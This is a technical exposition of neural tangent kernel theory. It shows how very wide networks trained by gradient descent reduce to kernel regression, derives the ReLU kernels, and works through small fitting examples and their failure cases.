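# Kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel as a model of how wide networks generalise from few samples

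## How a very wide network becomes kernel regression

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that governs how a neural network's predictions change during training. The NTK changes during training in a network of ordinary size but stays nearly constant in a very wide one. The trained wide network then makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression, an older curve-fitting method whose solution is given by a single linear algebra formula. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the NTK and proved the first form of this equivalence.

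A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$ and a list $\theta$ of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of $m$ neurons, where $m$ is the width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation). A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most reduces the error on the training samples.

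### Four points and too many curves

In *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) fitted a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 to the four points $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac13,1)$, $(\tfrac23,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The network has 3,001 parameters (three per neuron and one overall bias), but the data impose only four equations on them. A zigzag of straight segments passes through the points, as do a cubic and a curve that climbs to a million between the second and third points before coming back down. All of these have zero training error, so training error alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

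Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, describe the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly as a surface in the space of all settings. They hypothesise that when parameters far outnumber samples, this surface is large and passes close to most random starting points, and gradient descent converges to a nearby point on it. Counterexamples are easy to build for networks in general, but when the network behaves as a linear function of its parameters, the point that gradient descent reaches has an exact formula.

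### Kernels and the NTK

A kernel is a symmetric function $K(x,x')$ of two inputs that measures how much a training value at one input affects the prediction at the other. For training inputs $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the kernel matrix $K(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)$. For a new input $x$, $K(x,X)$ is the row of values $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_n)$. A kernel must also satisfy $c^\top K(X,X)\,c\ge 0$ for every choice of inputs and every vector $c$.

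The NTK is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

$$K_\theta(x,x')=\big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\big\rangle .$$

The kernel $K_\theta(x,x')$ determines how a small gradient step on one sample changes the prediction at another input. A step of size $\eta$ on the squared error $\tfrac12(f(x')-y')^2$ at a single sample changes the parameters by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$. To first order, this changes the prediction at another input $x$ by $-\eta\,K_\theta(x,x')\,(f(x')-y')$. If the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal, this first-order change is zero.

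A straight line $f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2x$ is the simplest case. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is $(1,x)$, so its kernel is $1+xx'$ whatever their values. With three training inputs, the kernel matrix has rank two and no inverse, which means a line cannot pass through three arbitrary points.

### From gradient descent to a formula

Use the average squared error, $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$, and let the steps become infinitely small, so that training runs in continuous time $t$ (gradient flow). The parameters then obey

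$$\dot\theta=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),$$

and the chain rule turns this into an equation for the prediction at any input:

$$\dot f_t(x)=-\frac1n\,K_{\theta(t)}(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-y\big).$$

Nothing approximate has happened yet. The difficulty is that the kernel depends on $\theta(t)$, which depends on the whole history of training.

Now replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial parameters $\theta_0$,

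$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\big\langle\theta-\theta_0,\ \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\big\rangle .$$

This is linear in the parameters but still as curved as ever in $x$. Its gradient is the same at every $\theta$, so its kernel keeps its initial value $K$ throughout, and the equation becomes one that undergraduates solve. Suppose the network starts at zero output. At the training inputs, the error $u_t=f_t(X)-y$ obeys $\dot u_t=-\frac1nK(X,X)u_t$ with $u_0=-y$, hence $u_t=-e^{-K(X,X)t/n}\,y$. Putting this back into the equation for a general $x$ and integrating from $0$ to $t$ gives

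$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,t/n}\big)\,y .$$

If every eigenvalue of $K(X,X)$ is positive, the exponential dies away and the network settles at

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}y ,$$

the kernel interpolant. Setting $x$ to a training input returns the training value exactly. Everywhere else the prediction is a weighted sum of the $n$ curves $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_n)$, with weights that solve an $n\times n$ linear system. The 3,001 parameters have dropped out.

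The formula for $f_t$ also gives the order in which the network learns. Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the training error shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. With two samples, and a kernel matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ off it, the eigenvalues are $a+b$ and $a-b$, so the network fits the average of the two values at rate $(a+b)/2$ and their difference at rate $(a-b)/2$. If the inputs are close together, $b$ is nearly $a$ and the difference takes a very long time to fit. The smallest eigenvalue determines how long the whole fit takes, and the same is true in current work such as *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026). For one-dimensional data, Lai and colleagues proved that this eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the smallest gap between inputs.

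### The fit with the smallest norm

So training picks out one curve among the infinitely many. There is a second description of that curve, which does not mention training.

Every kernel defines a kernel norm, which measures a function's complexity. For a function built from the kernel, $g=\sum_j c_jK(\cdot,z_j)$ with any points $z_j$, the squared norm is $\|g\|_K^2=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(z_i,z_j)$. The corresponding inner product satisfies $\langle g,K(\cdot,x)\rangle_K=g(x)$. The space of functions with finite norm consists of these sums and their limits. The kernel interpolant has the smallest norm of all functions in this space that pass through the data.

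The proof is short. Write the interpolant as $\hat f=\sum_j\alpha_jK(\cdot,x_j)$ with $\alpha=K(X,X)^{-1}y$, and let $g$ be any other function in the space that fits the data. Their difference $h=g-\hat f$ is zero at every training input, so

$$\langle\hat f,h\rangle_K=\sum_j\alpha_j\,h(x_j)=0 .$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|g\|_K^2=\|\hat f\|_K^2+\|h\|_K^2$, so $\|g\|_K$ is larger than $\|\hat f\|_K$ unless $h$ is zero everywhere. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) proves this result in much the same way, by projecting onto the span of the curves $K(\cdot,x_j)$.

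Equivalently, training moves the parameters no further than fitting the data requires. Every update is a linear combination of the $n$ gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$. Any other displacement that fits the data must contain an extra component orthogonal to all of these gradients, which makes it longer. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state that gradient flow on a quadratic cost ends at the minimiser closest to its starting point. The squared length of the displacement is $y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y$, which is also $\|\hat f\|_K^2$. The network can therefore reach a function with a large kernel norm only by moving its parameters a long way.

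The interpolant is often called the "smoothest" fit, meaning that it has the smallest kernel norm, but kernels differ a great deal in which wiggles add most to that norm. Any sensible kernel rules out the curve through the four points that rises to a million, but the choice between the zigzag and something rounder depends on the details of the kernel.

The norm also limits how wrong the interpolant can be. If the samples come without noise from a function $f^*$ of finite norm, then

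$$|f^*(x)-\hat f(x)|\le\|f^*\|_K\,\sqrt{K(x,x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)} .$$

Kanagawa and colleagues show that the square root equals the worst error over functions of norm at most one. This error is zero at the training inputs and depends on where the samples are, not on their values. The bound is hard to evaluate because it also depends on $\|f^*\|_K$, which nobody knows in advance and which can be huge or infinite if the kernel suits the target badly.

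### Why width freezes the kernel

All of this assumed that the linearised network is a fair stand-in for the real one. Width is what makes it so. Consider

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r),$$

with all parameters drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The derivative with respect to $a_r$ is $\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r)/\sqrt m$, so the output weights contribute

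$$\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r)\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x'+b_r)$$

to the NTK. That is an average over $m$ independent neurons. By the law of large numbers it settles at its expected value as $m$ grows, and the contributions of the inner weights and biases do the same. Two wide networks with different random parameters therefore have almost the same kernel.

A scaling argument, cleanest for a smooth activation, explains why the kernel then barely changes. The gradient has about $m$ entries of size $1/\sqrt m$, so its length is of order one, and the parameter vector only has to move a distance of order one to fit the data. Spread over all the neurons, this moves each parameter by about $1/\sqrt m$. Each gradient entry then changes by about $1/\sqrt m\times1/\sqrt m=1/m$, and the gradient as a whole by about $\sqrt m\times 1/m=1/\sqrt m$. The change in the kernel therefore tends to zero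 as $m$ grows, while the change in the output does not shrink.

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ matters as much as the width does. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to any training run that stays close to its linearisation, and they argued that its cause is a choice of scale. Their test compares the distance still to travel with the curvature of the model $h$ in its parameters $w$:

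$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y\|\ \frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\ll 1 .$$

Multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large number $\alpha$, while keeping its initial output at zero, makes $\kappa$ fall as $1/\alpha$, so even a small network becomes lazy. For a network with one hidden layer of width $m$ and a prefactor $\alpha(m)$ in front of the sum, the expected $\kappa$ is at most a constant times $m^{-1/2}+(m\,\alpha(m))^{-1}$. With $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms vanish as $m$ grows. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term does not vanish, and the network approaches the mean-field limit, which kernel regression does not describe. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) makes the same distinction between the NTK limit and a scaling known as μP. At infinite width, the μP network learns features, meaning that its internal representation adapts to the data, while the NTK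 network does not.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that this contrast is too simple. They trained ReLU networks on text and found that the last hidden layer as a whole moved by a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while no single neuron moved by more than about 0.1 on average. However, both figures rose with width, whereas in the theory the single-neuron movement shrinks, so the runs are poor evidence about the limit. The formula still holds if the layer shifts collectively, because the layer's length grows like $\sqrt m$. A shift of fixed size therefore becomes a vanishing fraction of that length, and the kernel, which averages over neurons, still converges to a constant.

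### What the theorems cover

Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the NTK at random initialisation converges to a fixed kernel as the layer widths go to infinity one after another. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial parameters. They also proved that, in the same limit, the NTK stays fixed during training for any finite time. Their proof of this second result assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which ReLU does not have, though they suspected that the assumption was unnecessary.

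A year later, in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) let all the widths grow together and analysed gradient descent with discrete steps. They showed that, at any given input of length at most one, the network differs from its linearisation by order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ throughout training. This bound applies to each input separately, but we want one that covers the entire curve between the samples. Lai and colleagues proved such a result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. With enough width, the trained network stays within any chosen tolerance of $f_t$ at all inputs in a bounded region and at all times simultaneously.

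The formula for the interpolant rests on these conditions:

1. The hidden layers are very wide for the number of samples. At a fixed width, Lee and colleagues saw the error of the linearisation grow with the size of the dataset.
2. The scaling is one that leads to the kernel regime, such as the $1/\sqrt m$ above (the NTK parameterisation). Other scalings can change the kernel, or remove it.
3. The learning rate is small. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the training error by $I-\eta K(X,X)/n$, which shrinks it in every direction only if $\eta$ is below $2n$ divided by the largest eigenvalue.
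4. The loss is the squared error, which is what made the equation for $u_t$ linear. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs go on growing indefinitely and there is no such closed form.
5. The network starts at zero output. Lai and colleagues arrange this by giving every neuron a twin with the same inner weights and the opposite output weight: the outputs cancel and the kernel survives. An ordinary random start adds a random term to the prediction.
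6. The kernel matrix has an inverse. For a ReLU network with biases, distinct inputs are enough. Without biases such a network satisfies $f(2x)=2f(x)$, so two inputs on the same ray from the origin cannot take arbitrary values.

The same wide network also has a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which is the covariance $\mathbb E[f(x;\theta_0)f(x';\theta_0)]$ of the network's outputs at random initialisation. Lee and colleagues showed that regression with this kernel gives the average prediction over random initialisations when gradient descent trains only the output layer. The NTK, by contrast, includes a contribution from every layer and describes training all of them.

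## Computing the kernel and fitting three points

The interpolant $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$ is the same formula for every wide network, and only the function $K$ differs from one network to another. For ReLU networks $K$ has a closed form, short enough that fitting three points takes a pocket calculator and a few minutes. The steps are:

1. Choose the architecture: the number of hidden layers, the activation, whether the neurons have biases, and the variances of the initial parameters.
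2. Write down the NTK of that architecture at infinite width.
3. Evaluate the NTK at every pair of training inputs to build the matrix $K(X,X)$. The matrix is symmetric, so $n$ samples need $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations.
4. Solve the linear system $K(X,X)\,\alpha=y$ for the coefficients $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$.
5. Predict with $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$ at any input $x$.

Only step 2 requires knowledge of neural networks. Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary linear algebra. Solving the linear system takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and happens once, after which each prediction takes $n$ kernel evaluations.

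### Two averages over random neurons

Take a neuron whose weights $w$ are independent standard normal numbers, and two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with an angle $\theta$ between them. The NTK of a ReLU network needs two averages over $w$. One is of the product of the neuron's outputs at the two inputs, and the other is of the product of its derivatives:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')]=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

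$$\mathbb E[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')]=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), derived these as the first two members of a family they named arc-cosine kernels, nine years before anyone had defined the NTK. (Their versions are twice as large, a convention that Lee and colleagues drop.)

The derivative of ReLU is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the average for the derivatives is the probability that $w$ has a positive inner product with both inputs. The signs of these inner products depend only on the direction of $w$'s projection onto the plane of $x$ and $x'$, and that direction is uniform on a circle. The directions within a right angle of $x$ form a half-circle, as do those within a right angle of $x'$. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of length $\pi-\theta$,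 so the probability is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$.

The average for the outputs follows by integration. Let both inputs have length one and write $c=\cos\theta$. An identity that Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2022), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove for general activations makes the derivative of the output average with respect to $c$ equal to the derivative average, $(\pi-\arccos c)/2\pi$. At $c=-1$ the inputs point in opposite directions, the neuron is always off for one of them, and the output average is zero. Integrating up from there gives

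$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)\Big).$$

Doubling an input doubles the output of a ReLU neuron without a bias, and this puts the lengths $\|x\|\,\|x'\|$ in front.

When the two inputs are the same, the output average is $\|x\|^2/2$. A ReLU therefore halves the mean square of its input, and many constructions include a factor of 2 in the weight variance to compensate.

### One term for each trained layer

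Lai and colleagues use the network

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\frac2m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r)+b,$$

with standard normal parameters. It differs from the one-hidden-layer network of the previous section by the factor $\sqrt2$ and by the overall bias $b$. A bias is the same thing as a weight on an extra input that always equals one, so write $z=(x,1)$ and let $\psi$ be the angle between $z$ and $z'$. Each group of parameters then contributes one term to the inner product of gradients.

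The output weights have derivatives $\sqrt{2/m}\;\sigma(w_r\cdot x+b_r)$. As $m$ grows, the sum of their products tends to twice the output average:

$$\frac1\pi\,\|z\|\,\|z'\|\big(\sin\psi+(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi\big).$$

The inner weights and biases have derivatives $\sqrt{2/m}\;a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x+b_r)\,z$. Since $a_r^2$ averages to one, the sum of their products tends to

$$\frac1\pi\,(\pi-\psi)\;z\cdot z' .$$

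The overall bias has derivative 1 and contributes 1. Because $\|z\|\|z'\|\cos\psi=z\cdot z'=1+x\cdot x'$, the three terms add up to

$$K(x,x')=\frac2\pi(\pi-\psi)(1+x\cdot x')+\frac1\pi\|z\|\,\|z'\|\sin\psi+1,$$

which is the formula that Lai and colleagues state for inputs of any dimension. The derivation also gives the kernel for a partly trained network: freeze a group of parameters at their initial values and its term disappears.

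### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers the same two averages apply again at each layer. The inputs to a neuron in a wide layer are sums over very many random neurons below, so they are jointly Gaussian, and two numbers per pair of inputs are enough to carry upwards. Lee and colleagues set out the recursion for weight variance $\sigma_w^2$, bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ and inputs with $d$ coordinates. The covariance $\Sigma^l$ of what enters the neurons of layer $l$ starts at

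$$\Sigma^1(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\,x\cdot x'+\sigma_b^2 .$$

At each layer, turn the covariance into an angle,

$$\cos\theta_l=\frac{\Sigma^l(x,x')}{\sqrt{\Sigma^l(x,x)\,\Sigma^l(x',x')}},$$

and apply the output average to get the next one:

$$\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{\Sigma^l(x,x)\,\Sigma^l(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta_l+(\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l\big)+\sigma_b^2 .$$

The tangent kernel $\Theta^l$ starts at $\Theta^1=\Sigma^1$ and grows by

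$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x')=\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{\pi-\theta_l}{2\pi}\,\Theta^l(x,x').$$

A network with $L$ hidden layers has NTK $\Theta^{L+1}$. In the last equation, $\Sigma^{L+1}$, which is also the NNGP kernel, is the contribution of the output layer. The other term is the contribution of all the layers below, which reaches the output only through neurons that are active for both inputs. The kernel of Lai and colleagues for one-dimensional inputs is the case $L=1$, with weight variance 1 in the hidden layer and 2 in the output layer, and bias variance 1 in both.

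For a network without biases and two perpendicular inputs $x$ and $x'$ of squared length $d$, setting $\sigma_w^2=2$ keeps the variance $\Sigma^l(x,x)$ at 2 in every layer and gives $\Theta^l(x,x)=2l$. The ratio $\Theta(x,x')/\Theta(x,x)$ is zero for a linear model, 0.159 with one hidden layer, 0.229 with two and 0.265 with three. So over the first few layers, greater depth increases the influence of a training value on predictions at inputs perpendicular to the training input.

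Cho and Saul built deep kernels by nesting the averages in the same way, but without the second term of the tangent recursion, because they had no trained inner layers to describe. They used the kernels in support vector machines, a standard kernel classifier, on two sets of 28-by-28-pixel images. The nested kernels worked well only when every layer above the first used the ReLU average. They had no formal explanation but suspected the ReLU average works because it preserves the lengths of the inputs (in their normalisation). The derivative average discards length, and the averages for higher powers distort it.

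### What biases and input lengths do

If the inputs are single real numbers and the network has no biases, the angle between two inputs is 0 when they have the same sign and $\pi$ when their signs differ. With the prefactor $\sqrt{2/m}$, the kernel is $2xx'$ for equal signs and 0 otherwise. Every predicted function is therefore linear on each side of the origin, with $f(0)=0$. Such a network can't fit the value 1 at the input 0, however wide it is or however long it is trained.

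Biases remove this restriction by lifting the line into the plane. The input $x$ becomes the vector $(x,1)$, and different values of $x$ now point in different directions. In higher dimensions, Simon and colleagues give a formula that shows the same effect for inputs of equal length. Biases replace the cosine $c$ between two inputs with

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

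If the two variances are equal, exactly opposite inputs ($c=-1$) have an effective cosine of 0. Biases make all inputs more similar by this measure, so no pair has an effective cosine of $-1$.

The kernel also depends on input length. On the line, $K(x,x)=3+2x^2$, which is 3 at $x=0$ and 203 at $x=10$. A gradient step on a sample at 10 therefore changes the prediction there about 68 times as much, per unit of error, as a step on a sample at 0 changes the prediction at 0. If all inputs have the same length, this imbalance goes away and the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs. Simon and colleagues call this a dot-product kernel and assume it in nearly all of their theory. Rescaling alone would turn $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ into the same input, so they first append a constant coordinate, which keeps distinct inputs distinct.

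### The kernel on a line

For one real input the general formula simplifies. The vector $(x,1)$ makes an angle $\arctan x$ with the vertical axis, so $\psi=|\arctan x-\arctan x'|$. The product $\|z\|\|z'\|\sin\psi$ is the area of the parallelogram with sides $(x,1)$ and $(x',1)$, and that area is $|x-x'|$. Hence

$$K(x,x')=2\Big(1-\frac{|\arctan x-\arctan x'|}{\pi}\Big)(1+xx')+\frac{|x-x'|}{\pi}+1 .$$

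The two absolute values give the kernel a corner at $x=x'$. Near that point, the arctangent term falls by $2|x-x'|/\pi$ and the other term rises by $|x-x'|/\pi$, so the kernel has a net drop of $|x-x'|/\pi$ in addition to its smooth part.

### Fitting three points

Let the samples be $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The kernel matrix has four different entries:

- $K(0,0)=2+0+1=3$.
- $K(1,1)=K(-1,-1)=2\cdot2+0+1=5$.
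- $K(0,1)=K(0,-1)=2\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac1\pi+1=2.818$, since $\arctan1=\pi/4$.
- $K(-1,1)=0+\tfrac2\pi+1=1.637$, since $1+xx'$ vanishes.

With the inputs in the order $-1,0,1$, the system to solve is

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&2.818&1.637\\2.818&3&2.818\\1.637&2.818&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\\\alpha_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The problem is symmetric about zero, so $\alpha_1=\alpha_3$, and only two equations remain:

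$$6.637\,\alpha_1+2.818\,\alpha_2=0,\qquad 5.637\,\alpha_1+3\,\alpha_2=1 .$$

The left equation gives $\alpha_1=-0.4247\,\alpha_2$. Substituting this into the right one leaves $0.6064\,\alpha_2=1$, so

$$\alpha_2=1.649,\qquad \alpha_1=\alpha_3=-0.700 .$$

The outer samples have training values of zero, but they get sizeable negative coefficients because the curve $1.649\,K(x,0)$ is 4.648 at $x=\pm1$ and the other two curves have to cancel it there.

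For a prediction at $x=0.5$, the kernel values are $K(0.5,-1)=2.080$, $K(0.5,0)=2.864$ and $K(0.5,1)=3.852$. Therefore

$$f(0.5)=-0.700\,(2.080+3.852)+1.649\times2.864=0.569 ,$$

with the unrounded coefficients. (The rounded ones give 0.570.)

A straight line between the samples would give 0.5. For these three points the sum of the three curves simplifies far enough to write out the whole prediction between $-1$ and $1$:

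$$f(x)=1+0.525\,\big(|x|-2\arctan|x|\big)-0.892\,x\arctan x .$$

The curve has the value 0.819 at $x=0.25$ and 0.288 at $x=0.75$, so it is above the straight line at those points as well. It has a corner at the sample $x=0$, where its slope jumps from $+0.525$ to $-0.525$. This corner comes from the corner in the kernel.

The same solve gives the squared kernel norm from the previous section, $y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y=\alpha_2=1.649$, so the parameters travel a distance of $\sqrt{1.649}\approx1.284$ in total, however many of them there are. The eigenvalues of the matrix are 9.199, 3.363 and 0.437. The smallest has eigenvector $(-0.455,\,1,\,-0.455)$, a bump in the middle, and most of the target lies along it. Training first shifts all three predictions together and then takes about $3/0.437\approx7$ units of time to cut the error in the bump by a factor of $e$.

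The prediction depends on the units of $x$. Halfway between the centre and the right-hand sample, it is 0.502 with the outer samples at $\pm0.1$, 0.569 with them at $\pm1$, and 0.411 with them at $\pm10$. The three datasets differ only in scale, but the biases have variance one, which fixes a length scale. Inputs much smaller than one are nearly indistinguishable to the network, while the biases have little effect for inputs much larger than one. A trained network should therefore be compared with the formula using the same scaled inputs for both.

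### Points that are close together

Even with biases and distinct inputs, the matrix in step 4 can come very close to having no inverse.

If two training inputs $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $\delta$ apart, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at most $\tfrac12\big(K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')\big)$. This is the matrix's quadratic form at the vector with $1/\sqrt2$ at $x$, $-1/\sqrt2$ at $x'$ and zeros elsewhere. The closed form shows that it is at most $\delta/\pi+\delta^2$ whenever $1+xx'$ is positive, which holds for any two close inputs.

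In the other direction, the proof in Lai and colleagues compares $K$ with the simpler kernel $1-|x-x'|/\pi$, whose matrix has an explicit inverse. For inputs within an interval of length $\pi$, with smallest gap $\delta$, the two bounds together are

$$\frac{\delta}{2\pi}\ \le\ \lambda_{\min}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{\pi}+\delta^2 .$$

For the three points above, $\delta=1$ and the bounds are 0.159 and 1.318, with the true value at 0.437.

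The eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the gap because of the derivative average. The quantity $K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')$ is the squared distance between the network's parameter gradients at the two inputs. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, studied such distances for each arc-cosine kernel separately. For nearby inputs, the squared distance shrinks like the square of the gap for the output average, but only in proportion to the gap for the derivative average. A ReLU neuron has a kink at one value of $x$, and its derivative differs between two inputs only if the kink falls between them, which happens for a share of the neurons roughly proportional to the gap.

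A nearly singular matrix produces large coefficients of opposite sign. With inputs 0 and 0.001 and values 0 and 0.01, the coefficients are about $-15.7$ and $15.7$. The prediction far away hardly notices, because $K(x,0)$ and $K(x,0.001)$ are almost equal there and the two contributions cancel down to something of order 0.01. In exact arithmetic, then, close points do no great harm to the fit so long as their values agree. (Noise makes them disagree, and the usual answer is a ridge or an early stop.)

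On a computer, though, rounding errors can make the solution inaccurate. For 1,000 equally spaced inputs on $[0,1]$, the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is between 0.00016 and 0.00032 and its largest is around 3,500, a ratio of more than ten million. Single precision has about seven significant digits, and solving the system can lose all of them. Double precision has about sixteen, which leaves plenty. The slowest part of training takes a time $n/\lambda_{\min}$, which is between 3 million and 6.3 million units here and grows as $n^2$ for equally spaced points.

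### Six points that a network without biases cannot fit

The second failure has nothing to do with close points. Put the inputs on the unit circle and remove all the biases. Simon and colleagues give the kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network in this case as

$$K(x,x')=\frac1{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. Now place six inputs $x_0,\dots,x_5$ at equal spacings of 60 degrees and give them the labels $+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1$.

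No function built from this kernel fits these labels. To prove it, replace $x$ with $-x$, which changes $\theta$ to $\pi-\theta$. The sines cancel in the difference and the cosine terms combine to give

$$K(x,x')-K(-x,x')=\frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+2\theta\cos\theta}{2\pi}=\cos\theta=x\cdot x' .$$

Any prediction $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$ therefore satisfies

$$f(x)-f(-x)=v\cdot x,\qquad v=\sum_i\alpha_ix_i .$$

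The odd part of $f$, meaning the part that changes sign with $x$, is linear. On the hexagon, $-x_k$ is three places after $x_k$ and has the opposite label. A perfect fit needs $v\cdot x_0=2$, $v\cdot x_1=-2$ and $v\cdot x_2=2$, so $v\cdot(x_0-x_1+x_2)=6$. But $x_0-x_1+x_2=0$, so a perfect fit is impossible.

One row of the kernel matrix is $1,\ 0.471,\ -0.029,\ 0,\ -0.029,\ 0.471$, and the alternating sum of its unrounded entries is exactly zero. So the alternating pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and the matrix has no inverse even though the inputs are as far apart as six points on a circle can be. Li (2021), in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation*, states that a kernel can interpolate arbitrary data if it is strictly positive-definite, meaning that $c^\top K(X,X)c$ is positive for every nonzero $c$ and every set of distinct inputs. If this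 quantity can also be zero, interpolation may fail for some data.

It would be natural to blame the infinite-width approximation, but the network has the same defect at any width. ReLU splits as $\sigma(u)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|$, so a one-hidden-layer network without biases computes

$$\sum_r a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)=\tfrac12\sum_r a_r\,w_r\cdot x+\tfrac12\sum_r a_r\,|w_r\cdot x| ,$$

a linear function plus an even one, whatever its parameters. On the hexagon the best it can do under squared error is to predict zero at all six inputs. If it starts at zero output, the gradient of the error is zero too, and training never moves.

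This kernel can fit four equally spaced points with alternating labels, because opposite points then share a label and an even function can fit them. Six is the smallest even number of equally spaced points whose alternating labels the kernel cannot fit.

Either of two changes to the architecture repairs it. With biases, in the version of Lai and colleagues, the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern rises from 0 to 0.295, against a diagonal entry of 5. A second hidden layer without biases raises it to 1.333, against a diagonal entry of 6 when $\sigma_w^2=2$. The network can now fit the six labels, though with biases the alternating pattern still trains about 60 times more slowly than a constant one does. (How fast these eigenvalues fall for ever finer patterns is a subject of its own.)

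Lai and colleagues prove that biases always suffice to make the kernel matrix invertible by using the lifted inputs $(x,1)$. After rescaling to length one, these all lie on the upper half of a sphere, where no two points are opposite. They then expand the kernel in powers of the cosine between two inputs. For distinct inputs the cosine is strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so its $k$-th power tends to zero as $k$ grows, and the matrix of $k$-th powers approaches the identity. The expansion has infinitely many terms with positive coefficients, and one nearly-identity matrix is enough to make the sum invertible. The argument fails on the full circle because opposite inputs have cosine $-1$, whose powers alternate between $-1$ and $1$ instead of tending to zero.

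### Software

For a network with one hidden layer, the closed-form kernel and a linear solver take a dozen lines of code in any numerical language. Deeper or convolutional networks take more work. Google Research's *Fast and Easy Infinitely Wide Networks with Neural Tangents*, which introduced a library for this work in 2020, estimated that deriving and implementing the infinite-width version of a new architecture by hand could take months.

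Google's *Neural Tangents* library runs on JAX, a Python system for numerical computing. The user stacks layers as for an ordinary network and gets three functions. Two initialise and run a finite network, and the third, `kernel_fn`, evaluates the infinite-width kernel on two lists of inputs. According to the library's documentation, `kernel_fn` can return the NTK or the NNGP kernel, and the library's prediction functions then carry out steps 3 to 5 for the squared error, at any training time or at convergence. If an architecture's kernel has no closed form, another function estimates it by averaging over random finite networks.

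The layers use the NTK parameterisation by default, but the user has to enable biases. The three-point example uses standard deviation 1 for both weights and biases in the hidden layer, and $\sqrt2$ for weights and 1 for biases in the output layer. Without biases, the kernel is homogeneous and cannot fit the sample $(0,1)$.

The kernel is quick to compute for a handful of samples, but large datasets and complex kernels can take much longer. Google reports that the kernels of three convolutional networks each took between 316 and 508 GPU-hours to compute on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images.

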